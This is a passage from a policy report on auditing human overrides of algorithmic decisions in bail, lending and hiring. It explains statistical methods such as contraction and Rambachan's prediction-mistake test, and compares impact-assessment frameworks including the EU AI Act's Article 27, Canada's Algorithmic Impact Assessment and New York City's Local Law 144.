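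**The relationship may not be a straight line.** Suppose the last 10 per cent of applicants, whom even the lenient officer refuses, would default 40 per cent of the time. The true rate for everyone is then 13 per cent (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40), not the 11 per cent that a straight line gives. In the court example, a more flexible curve gave 13.5 per cent for all defendants instead of 14.7, which would make the judges look slightly worse. The risk of error is greatest where even the most lenient reviewer refuses many people.

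**Reviewers may have goals other than the measured outcome.** The method assumes that judges release people in order of expected misconduct. A judge trying to prevent violence may look unskilled if the measured outcome is mostly missed court dates. The court results held up under other definitions of misconduct, but a bank officer may have goals that no record measures.

**The reviewer may change the outcome.** If the stronger judges prevented misconduct by ordering treatment and supervision, the comparison mixes skill at prediction with skill at choosing release conditions.

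Comparisons at the same release rate also don't measure how strict a judge is. A judge who ranks defendants perfectly but needlessly detains half of them still gets an excellent result. An auditor who cares about needless detention has to examine the release rate separately.

Near-random assignment can also help measure disparities. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used it to estimate average misconduct risk for Black and white defendants in New York City, including those whom judges detained. They could then compare release rates while allowing for differences in risk, and they attributed about two-thirds of the gap to racial discrimination. A bank that assigns applications to officers at random could check in the same way whether officers who override the AI refuse too many good borrowers from one group.

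### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes an older method that also relies on lenient reviewers but does not fit a line. The method, called *contraction*, tests a model when outcomes exist only for people a judge released. It starts with the cases the most lenient reviewer approved and has the model remove the riskiest ones.

Suppose a lenient officer approves 90 of 100 applicants, and nine default. A strict officer approves 70 of 100 similar applicants, and six default. The bank takes the lenient officer's 90 loans and removes the 20 that the system rates riskiest. If four of the remaining 70 defaulted, the system appears to do better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

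This comparison is easy to explain because it uses only observed outcomes. But it can't show how the system would perform at approval rates above 90 per cent, and it depends on one officer's cases, so the difference between four and six defaults could easily be luck. The system also didn't select the 70 loans alone, because the lenient officer had already refused ten people. If that officer used information the system didn't have, the system gets credit for it.

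### Testing for mistakes in prediction

The methods so far estimate how well a system would do in the reviewer's place. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, instead tests whether a reviewer's decisions could make sense at all, by checking whether the reviewer ranked cases in the wrong order. This test produced the estimate that at least 20 per cent of New York judges make systematic mistakes.

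Suppose an officer approves some applicants with missed payments on their records, and 30 per cent of them default. The same officer refuses 40 per cent of applicants with clean records and approves the rest, of whom 5 per cent default. The bank doesn't know how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted, but a lenient colleague approves 95 per cent of similar clean-record applicants, and 8 per cent of those default.

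Even if every clean-record applicant the colleague refuses would default, the default rate for the whole clean-record group is at most 0.95 × 8 + 5, or 12.6 per cent. The officer's own approvals account for 0.6 × 5, or 3 points of that, which leaves at most 9.6 points for the 40 per cent the officer refuses. Their default rate is therefore at most 9.6/0.4, or 24 per cent.

The officer has approved people with an average risk of 30 per cent and refused people with an average risk of 24 per cent or less. No single action threshold can explain both decisions, however much extra information the officer has. Approving some of the refused applicants in place of some of the approved ones would reduce defaults without changing the number of loans.

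The test's result depends on which characteristics the auditor allows to affect the threshold. If loans to people with missed payments are smaller or carry higher interest, the bank may sensibly accept more risk on them, and the officer has made no mistake. Rambachan proves that if every recorded characteristic may affect the threshold, the test usually can't detect a mistake. It also can't detect one if the missing outcomes could take any value. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied his approach to New York judges because an apparent mistake may reflect a judge's preferences or information missing from the data.

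Rambachan's test allows judges to differ in their extra information and in how they weigh errors. He argues that an influential earlier comparison of New York judges with an algorithm depended on the judges being alike in both respects. Because his assumptions are weaker, the test misses many mistakes, so an officer who passes it may still be worse than the system.

The mistakes he found were mostly about defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, with judges treating the two groups too similarly. Letting an algorithm decide only those cases did at least as well as the judges on a measure that combined missed court dates with detention. Letting it decide every case could do better or worse, depending on how the measure weighted missed court dates against detention.

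### When no outcome would settle the question

An employer may never learn whether a rejected candidate deserved an interview. Even for candidates it hires, job performance also depends on the manager and the work. In such cases, the best available standard may be the judgment of an expert panel with plenty of time, but such a review is too expensive for more than a few files.

Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, propose a way to make a small panel go further. Models trained on people's decisions tend to reproduce those people's biases. This is usually a problem, but here it allows a model to stand in for each recruiter:

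1. Train a separate model to imitate each recruiter's past decisions.
2. Adjust the model's cut-offs so that it doesn't add a bias of its own. For example, if a recruiter interviewed 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the model should too.
3. Run the model on the files that the panel has judged, which the recruiter need never have seen.
4. Compare the model's errors for each group.

Suppose the panel finds 60 women and 60 men who deserve an interview. A model that predicts one recruiter's decisions selects 42 of the women and 54 of the men, or 70 and 90 per cent. The recruiter's estimated bias is 20 percentage points, even though the recruiter never judged these candidates. Comparing interview rates alone would not show this bias, because one group might have had more qualified candidates.

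In the researchers' tests, the method did at least as well as the alternatives. Their proof that it works assumes the model can correctly represent how the recruiter's decisions depend on the recorded facts. This is hard with overrides, because a recruiter may reject the system's choice over something a candidate said in an interview, and a model based only on the application can't reproduce that decision. The method may then classify good use of extra information as bias, or miss a bias that appears only in conversation. The panel's files also have to resemble the recruiter's usual ones.

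Agreement among experts is a cheaper substitute for a panel. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) suggests using experts' consistent decisions to fill in missing outcomes. If every experienced officer refuses applicants with forged payslips, a bank can reasonably treat those refusals as correct without lending to the applicants. But officers may also consistently refuse market traders out of a shared prejudice, so the researchers recommend learning from agreement only where there is reason to think it comes from expertise. For the same reason, Dong and colleagues avoid using the recruiters' combined decisions as the right answer.

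### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random display of recommendations | A trial, with outcomes for people treated leniently | Seeing the advice affects people only through the decision | Whether advice improves decisions, and limits on how the system alone would do |
| Extrapolation from lenient reviewers | Many reviewers with near-random cases | The line holds beyond the observed approval rates | Whether reviewers predict better than the system at their own approval rates |
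| Contraction | One very lenient reviewer with many cases | The lenient reviewer's refusals don't flatter the system | How the system compares with stricter reviewers |
| Rambachan's test | Detailed records and limits on the missing outcomes | Certain facts don't affect the reviewer's threshold | That a reviewer makes some mistakes, but not that one makes none |
| Models of each reviewer | Past decisions and a panel's verdicts on a few files | The models imitate the reviewers correctly | Differences in a reviewer's errors between groups |

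A bank that can run a trial should usually start with one, because it controls the random assignment and doesn't have to guess the shape of a line, as it would with extrapolation. The trial won't show which officers override well unless each decides a great many cases. Extrapolation is better for comparing officers, though it also needs many cases from each.

### When the outcome itself is biased

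All of these methods treat the recorded outcome, or the panel's verdict, as the truth. But courts record arrests rather than crimes, so these methods can score bad decisions as good ones.

Suppose 20 of every 100 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods would commit an offence if released. Police arrest half of the offenders in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. One judge sees 100 defendants from each neighbourhood and releases 50 from each at random. On average, the released defendants commit 20 offences and are rearrested for 7.5 of them. A second judge with the same caseload detains everyone from the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and releases everyone from the other. The defendants this judge releases also commit 20 offences, but they are rearrested for only five.

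The colleague's rearrest rate is a third lower, although the decisions prevented no additional crime. A randomised trial would make advice that pushed judges in this direction look better, because it would count rearrests in both halves. Extrapolation would recover the missing rearrests but not the missing crimes, and contraction would make a tool look better if it chose people from the heavily patrolled neighbourhood for detention. Rambachan's test could even classify the fairer judge's decisions as a prediction mistake, because that judge released people with a 10 per cent chance of rearrest while detaining people with a 5 per cent chance. An expert panel could make the same error if it relied on arrest records.

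*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* argues that, contrary to a common view, extra information can make a risk score worse. In the example, adding a person's neighbourhood would improve predictions of rearrest but also make the tool treat equally dangerous people differently.

Auditors also can't find this kind of bias by studying the same records more closely. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, ordinary data can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from how people recorded the outcome. Comparing the outcome with a related one sometimes helps. For example, missed court dates depend less on where police patrol than rearrests do, so an auditor should suspect bias if a group looks much riskier on one measure than on the other. But missing court is a different kind of misconduct from committing a crime,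 so a group's risk could differ between the two without any bias in the records.

Loan defaults can have the same flaw, although they look more objective. If the bank grants payment holidays to salaried staff more readily than to market traders, it will record fewer defaults among salaried staff than among traders with the same money troubles. An officer who refuses traders will then appear to predict defaults well. Before judging overrides, the bank should count missed payments the same way for every borrower, including those whom an officer later excused.

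## What do existing assessment frameworks ask about overrides and joint outcomes?

Organisations that use AI to make decisions about people often have to complete an impact assessment or commission an audit. Most of the main frameworks for these deal almost entirely with the AI system, even though they are an obvious place to state when reviewers should override it and to check whether the final decisions are fair.

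The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) is a voluntary checklist that an EU expert group published in 2020. Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance on impact assessments from two international standards bodies. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is compulsory for federal departments. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring tools.

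The table compares the frameworks on the same four questions. The Canadian question numbers come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), and the wording of Article 27 comes from *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*.

| Instrument | Does it ask for override criteria? | Does it ask how extra information enters? | Does it measure the decision after human review? | Does it follow disparity across steps and over time? |
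|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI (2020) | No. Type of oversight, training, a way to stop the system (Requirement 1) | No | No | Time only. Testing the system for bias throughout its life (Requirement 5) |
| AI Act, Article 27 | No. How the deployer carries out oversight (27(1)(e)) | No. A general description of the process (27(1)(a)) | No. Risks of harm, without measurement (27(1)(d)) | No. Updates when the facts change (27(2)) |
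| HUDERIA (2024) | No. A plan to reduce risks (mitigation plan) | No | No. Severity and likelihood of harm (risk and impact assessment) | Time only. Repeated reviews (iterative review) |
| NIST framework 1.0 (2023) | Partly. Documented oversight processes (MAP 3.5), a way to override (MANAGE 4.1) | Partly. The limits of what the system knows (MAP 2.2) | Not specified. Fairness and bias in general (MEASURE 2.11) | Time only. Monitoring in use (MEASURE 2.4) |
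| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | No heading on this (clause 6) | No heading on this (clause 6) | No heading on this (clause 6) | Time only. Monitoring and review (clause 5) |
| Canada (2025 text) | No. A log of overrides (12.3.1) | Partly. Whether the system uses everything the client provides (12.12) | Unclear. "System performance" for different groups (8.16) | Partly. Downstream effects (8.16.1.3), changes in performance (12.19) |
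| New York City | No | No | No. The tool's scores or selections (bias audit rules) | No. A separate audit of each tool every year |

ISO publishes only the headings of its standard for free, so the full text may cover more. NIST's framework comes closest to treating the person and the system as one process. One of its appendices says that the two together can make more biased decisions than either alone, but lists this as a subject for further research. Organisations can also choose which parts of the framework to apply.

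Several of the instruments cover monitoring a system over time, but they seldom cover tracking a case from one step to the next. A bank that checked the accuracy of its credit scores for applicants every month would notice a decline, but it could still miss that its loan officers had started refusing market traders.

### Article 27 and the unfinished European standards

Article 27 will apply to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers will not have to complete the assessment, even though the Act classes hiring tools as high-risk. Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, the same date as for the Act's other duties on these systems.

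The Dutch lending desk could meet the item on human oversight by writing that an officer reviews each recommendation and may override it. A desk whose officers widened the gap between men's and women's approval rates could truthfully write the same. A careful bank might list its officers' bias among the risks of harm, but the article doesn't require it to measure the final decisions.

The bank must send its results to a regulator on a template that the EU's AI Office has to write. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes elements for a model template. The AI Office could probably include questions about overrides under the existing items on oversight and risk without a change in the law.

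European standards might also fill the gap. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In October 2025 they adopted special measures to finish the main AI Act standards by the end of 2026. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. But a standard that covers every kind of high-risk system can hardly specify when a loan officer should override a credit score. At most, it could require each provider or deployer to write its own criterion for overrides.

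### How Canada scores human involvement

Canadian departments can't avoid the assessment by adding a person to the process. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules cover systems that assist an officer, even when the officer makes the final decision.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current scoring:

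1. The department answers 65 questions about risk. The points add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.
2. It answers 41 questions about measures to reduce the risk, for at most 77 points.
3. If it gets at least 80 per cent of those 77 points, which takes 62, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise, it deducts nothing.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Level I goes up to 25 per cent, Level II to 50, Level III to 75 and Level IV to 100.

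The level determines what the department must do. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* adds that outside experts must review every system at Level II or above.

Because the deduction is all or nothing, a small measure can remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision. Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, or 53 per cent of the maximum, and 61 mitigation points. This places it at Level III, where the requirement applies. One more mitigation point would reduce the score to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and move the system to Level II, where it does not. Keeping a log of overrides earned one point in an earlier version of the questionnaire. If it still does, a department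 could avoid the requirement by promising to log overrides. Few systems will be so close to both cut-offs, but the example shows that, under this scoring method, recording human review can partly substitute for requiring it.

A completed assessment shows that the human step counted for little under the earlier version. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that sorts requests to recalculate unemployment benefits. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise a person's benefits, lower them or leave them unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and send the rest to officers.

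| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| The system supports an officer, who shares in the decision | 2 risk points |
| The system uses data from several sources | 4 risk points |
| The system connects to other IT systems | 4 risk points |
| A human can override the system | 2 mitigation points |
| The department logs overrides | 1 mitigation point |

The model's raw score of 30 put it at Level I. It earned 29 mitigation points, too few to qualify for the deduction, so the three points for overrides had no effect on the result.

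The answers also obscure an important difference between cases that officers review and cases that they don't. Officers work on the recalculations that the model expects to matter. The department closes the others without an officer's review, apart from random spot checks and cases where the claimant gets in touch, so officers can't override the predictions in files they never see. The department reports that the model identifies "no change" cases with 90 per cent accuracy. If this means that nine in ten of the closed cases are correct, then 100 of every 1,000 would have changed someone's benefits. The department says the worst case is a person who was due more money but whose file the model marked as "no change".

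The 2025 text omits the earlier question about whether a human can override the system but keeps the one about the log. It also includes questions about training on automation bias and about whether the system uses all the information the client provides. The answer to that last question could reveal that the system ignores a letter from the client's doctor, but the department can answer "no" without explaining what an officer should do about the letter.

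Question 8.16 is the closest the questionnaire comes to covering joint outcomes. It covers whether the department has assessed "system performance" for people of different ages, races and genders, to verify that "decisions and outcomes" are fair. A department could reasonably take this to mean the officers' final decisions, or only the model's predictions. If the department finds differences, it must state whether it considered their downstream effects, which is more than most of the other instruments require.

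Staff who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where the department claims no credit, but not for risk questions, where it records the smallest risk. A department that doesn't know how much harm a wrong decision would do may therefore get a lower impact level than one that has found out.

Departments complete the assessment during design and again before launch, when officers haven't yet overridden any decisions. Later updates could report what officers did. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes that departments document overrides and use them to find and correct problems with the system. It doesn't mention checking whether the overrides were right.

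The public may see little of that evidence. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines the assessment of Canada's visitor-visa models, which are at Level II. The immigration department describes bias tests and a log of overrides but repeatedly notes that the documents are not public. The department also doesn't show officers the models' rules or analysis, which helps keep their judgment independent but prevents them from telling which facts a favourable finding is already based on.

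### What New York's audit computes

New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring and promotion tools every year, and to post a summary of the results. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selects. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share that scores above the median:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median / people in the group

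impact ratio = the group's rate / the highest rate of any group

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a poor result and keep using the tool unless other laws on discrimination forbid it.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. The employer's tool scores them all, and its recruiters choose 100 to interview.

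| | Men | Women | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 260 | 240 | 0.92 |
| Score in the top tenth | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Recruiters interview | 70 | 30 | 0.43 |

The posted impact ratio would be 0.92. It would not reflect the larger gap among the top scores, which matter most to a recruiter with 100 places. Nor would it show that recruiters overrode the tool to give ten places to lower-scoring men instead of women in the top tenth. If recruiters at another company had corrected the tool's imbalance, the audit would not show that either. An employer using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit of other employers' applicants, which contains nothing about the employer's own recruiters.

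The law also leaves out many shared decisions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several needs no audit. It is hard to verify that recruiters treat the score this way without studying their decisions, which the audit does not cover.

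### Who complied with the New York law

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for posted audits, and the students found 18. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer may use no such tool or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, and outsiders can't tell which.

The city's enforcement has not resolved this uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller examined the responsible agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper reports that the agency had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency.

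The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants who don't know that a tool scored them are unlikely to complain, so a system that relies on complaints is likely to miss these employers.

The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints better, train its staff, and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. Interviews, unlike software demonstrations, could show how much weight recruiters give a score.

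### Do assessments change systems or decisions?

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), 38 university students played roles such as product manager and completed one of three assessments, including Canada's, for an imaginary AI system. Their answers before and after the exercise suggest that it could change their views of the system's risks and of who was responsible for dealing with them. But the students had no real system to change, and they found faults with both the forms and the exercise.

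*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that analyses employee reviews and found that it contained little explanation of why the tool might cause harm. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) analysed 409 entries in Canada's federal register of AI systems and found that the register leaves out much of the human judgment and context around those systems. The register therefore provides little information about joint outcomes, even where a department has studied them.

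World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that people may misread the ratings that such tools produce, especially without enough guidance. A Level I rating means only that the department expects the decision to do little harm, but a manager could easily take it as certifying that the officers handle the decision well.

The Canadian benefits model shows that an assessment can record weaknesses without fixing them. The department answered that it had not analysed the data for effects on different genders and other groups, had not consulted anyone outside the federal government, and had no way for users to give feedback. Because the model was at Level I, the directive required no peer review, staff training or special approval.

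None of these studies compares the decisions people received before and after an assessment. A department may have dropped a bad system after going through the questions, leaving no published assessment to study. The benefits of assessments could therefore be larger than they look, but nobody has measured them.

### Should assessments cover the joint process?

The case for assessing joint outcomes is that an assessment of the system alone can miss discrimination. In a European Commission experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals still preferred German applicants to Italian ones when they used a system that ignored nationality. An audit of that system alone would have found it fair and missed the disadvantage to Italian applicants.

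The wording of the questions also matters. The professionals in that experiment followed a biased system even after a warning about discrimination, so a checkbox confirming that staff know about bias would probably do little to protect applicants.

Crick proposes testing human involvement for controllability, authority and contestability, and argues that claims of meaningful oversight need evidence. In May 2026, the EU's data protection supervisor published a checklist of features that could make human intervention more effective, but describes it as a tool for reflection, not for formal compliance assessment (EDPS, 2026).

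Cost is a fair objection to asking whether overrides are correct, since finding out may take seeded test cases, expert panels or years of repayment data. But it is not a fair objection to comparing the system's recommendations with the final decisions, which requires only records that an organisation should already have. In the New York example, the auditor would need one more list, showing whom the recruiters interviewed.

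Privacy is a more serious problem at later stages because fewer people remain in each group. An employer that hires 12 people a year might hire two from one ethnic group, too few to calculate a reliable ratio or keep them anonymous. The employer could combine several years of data or give the figures only to the regulator. New York's auditors are already allowed to leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which protects some people's privacy but makes discrimination against them harder to find.

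An assessment form that rewards a particular override rate could encourage people to make harmful overrides just to meet it. A regulator should therefore ask for the rate alongside evidence about whether the overrides were right, and should not set a target for the rate.

Employers may also have a reason not to measure the gap in their final decisions, because doing so creates evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. Under the New York law, a company might respond to this risk by deciding that its tool is only one factor among several and therefore needs no audit. More demanding audit questions could then reduce the number of employers who answer any, unless the law covers every tool whose output recruiters see.

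The easiest useful addition would be for each organisation to write down its override criterion before launch, then report override rates in each direction and the disparity before and after review. The criterion could go in any of the existing pre-launch assessments. The figures have to come later, perhaps after a year of decisions, and the regulator would need to require an update on a fixed date because Article 27 leaves the deployer to judge whether anything has changed.
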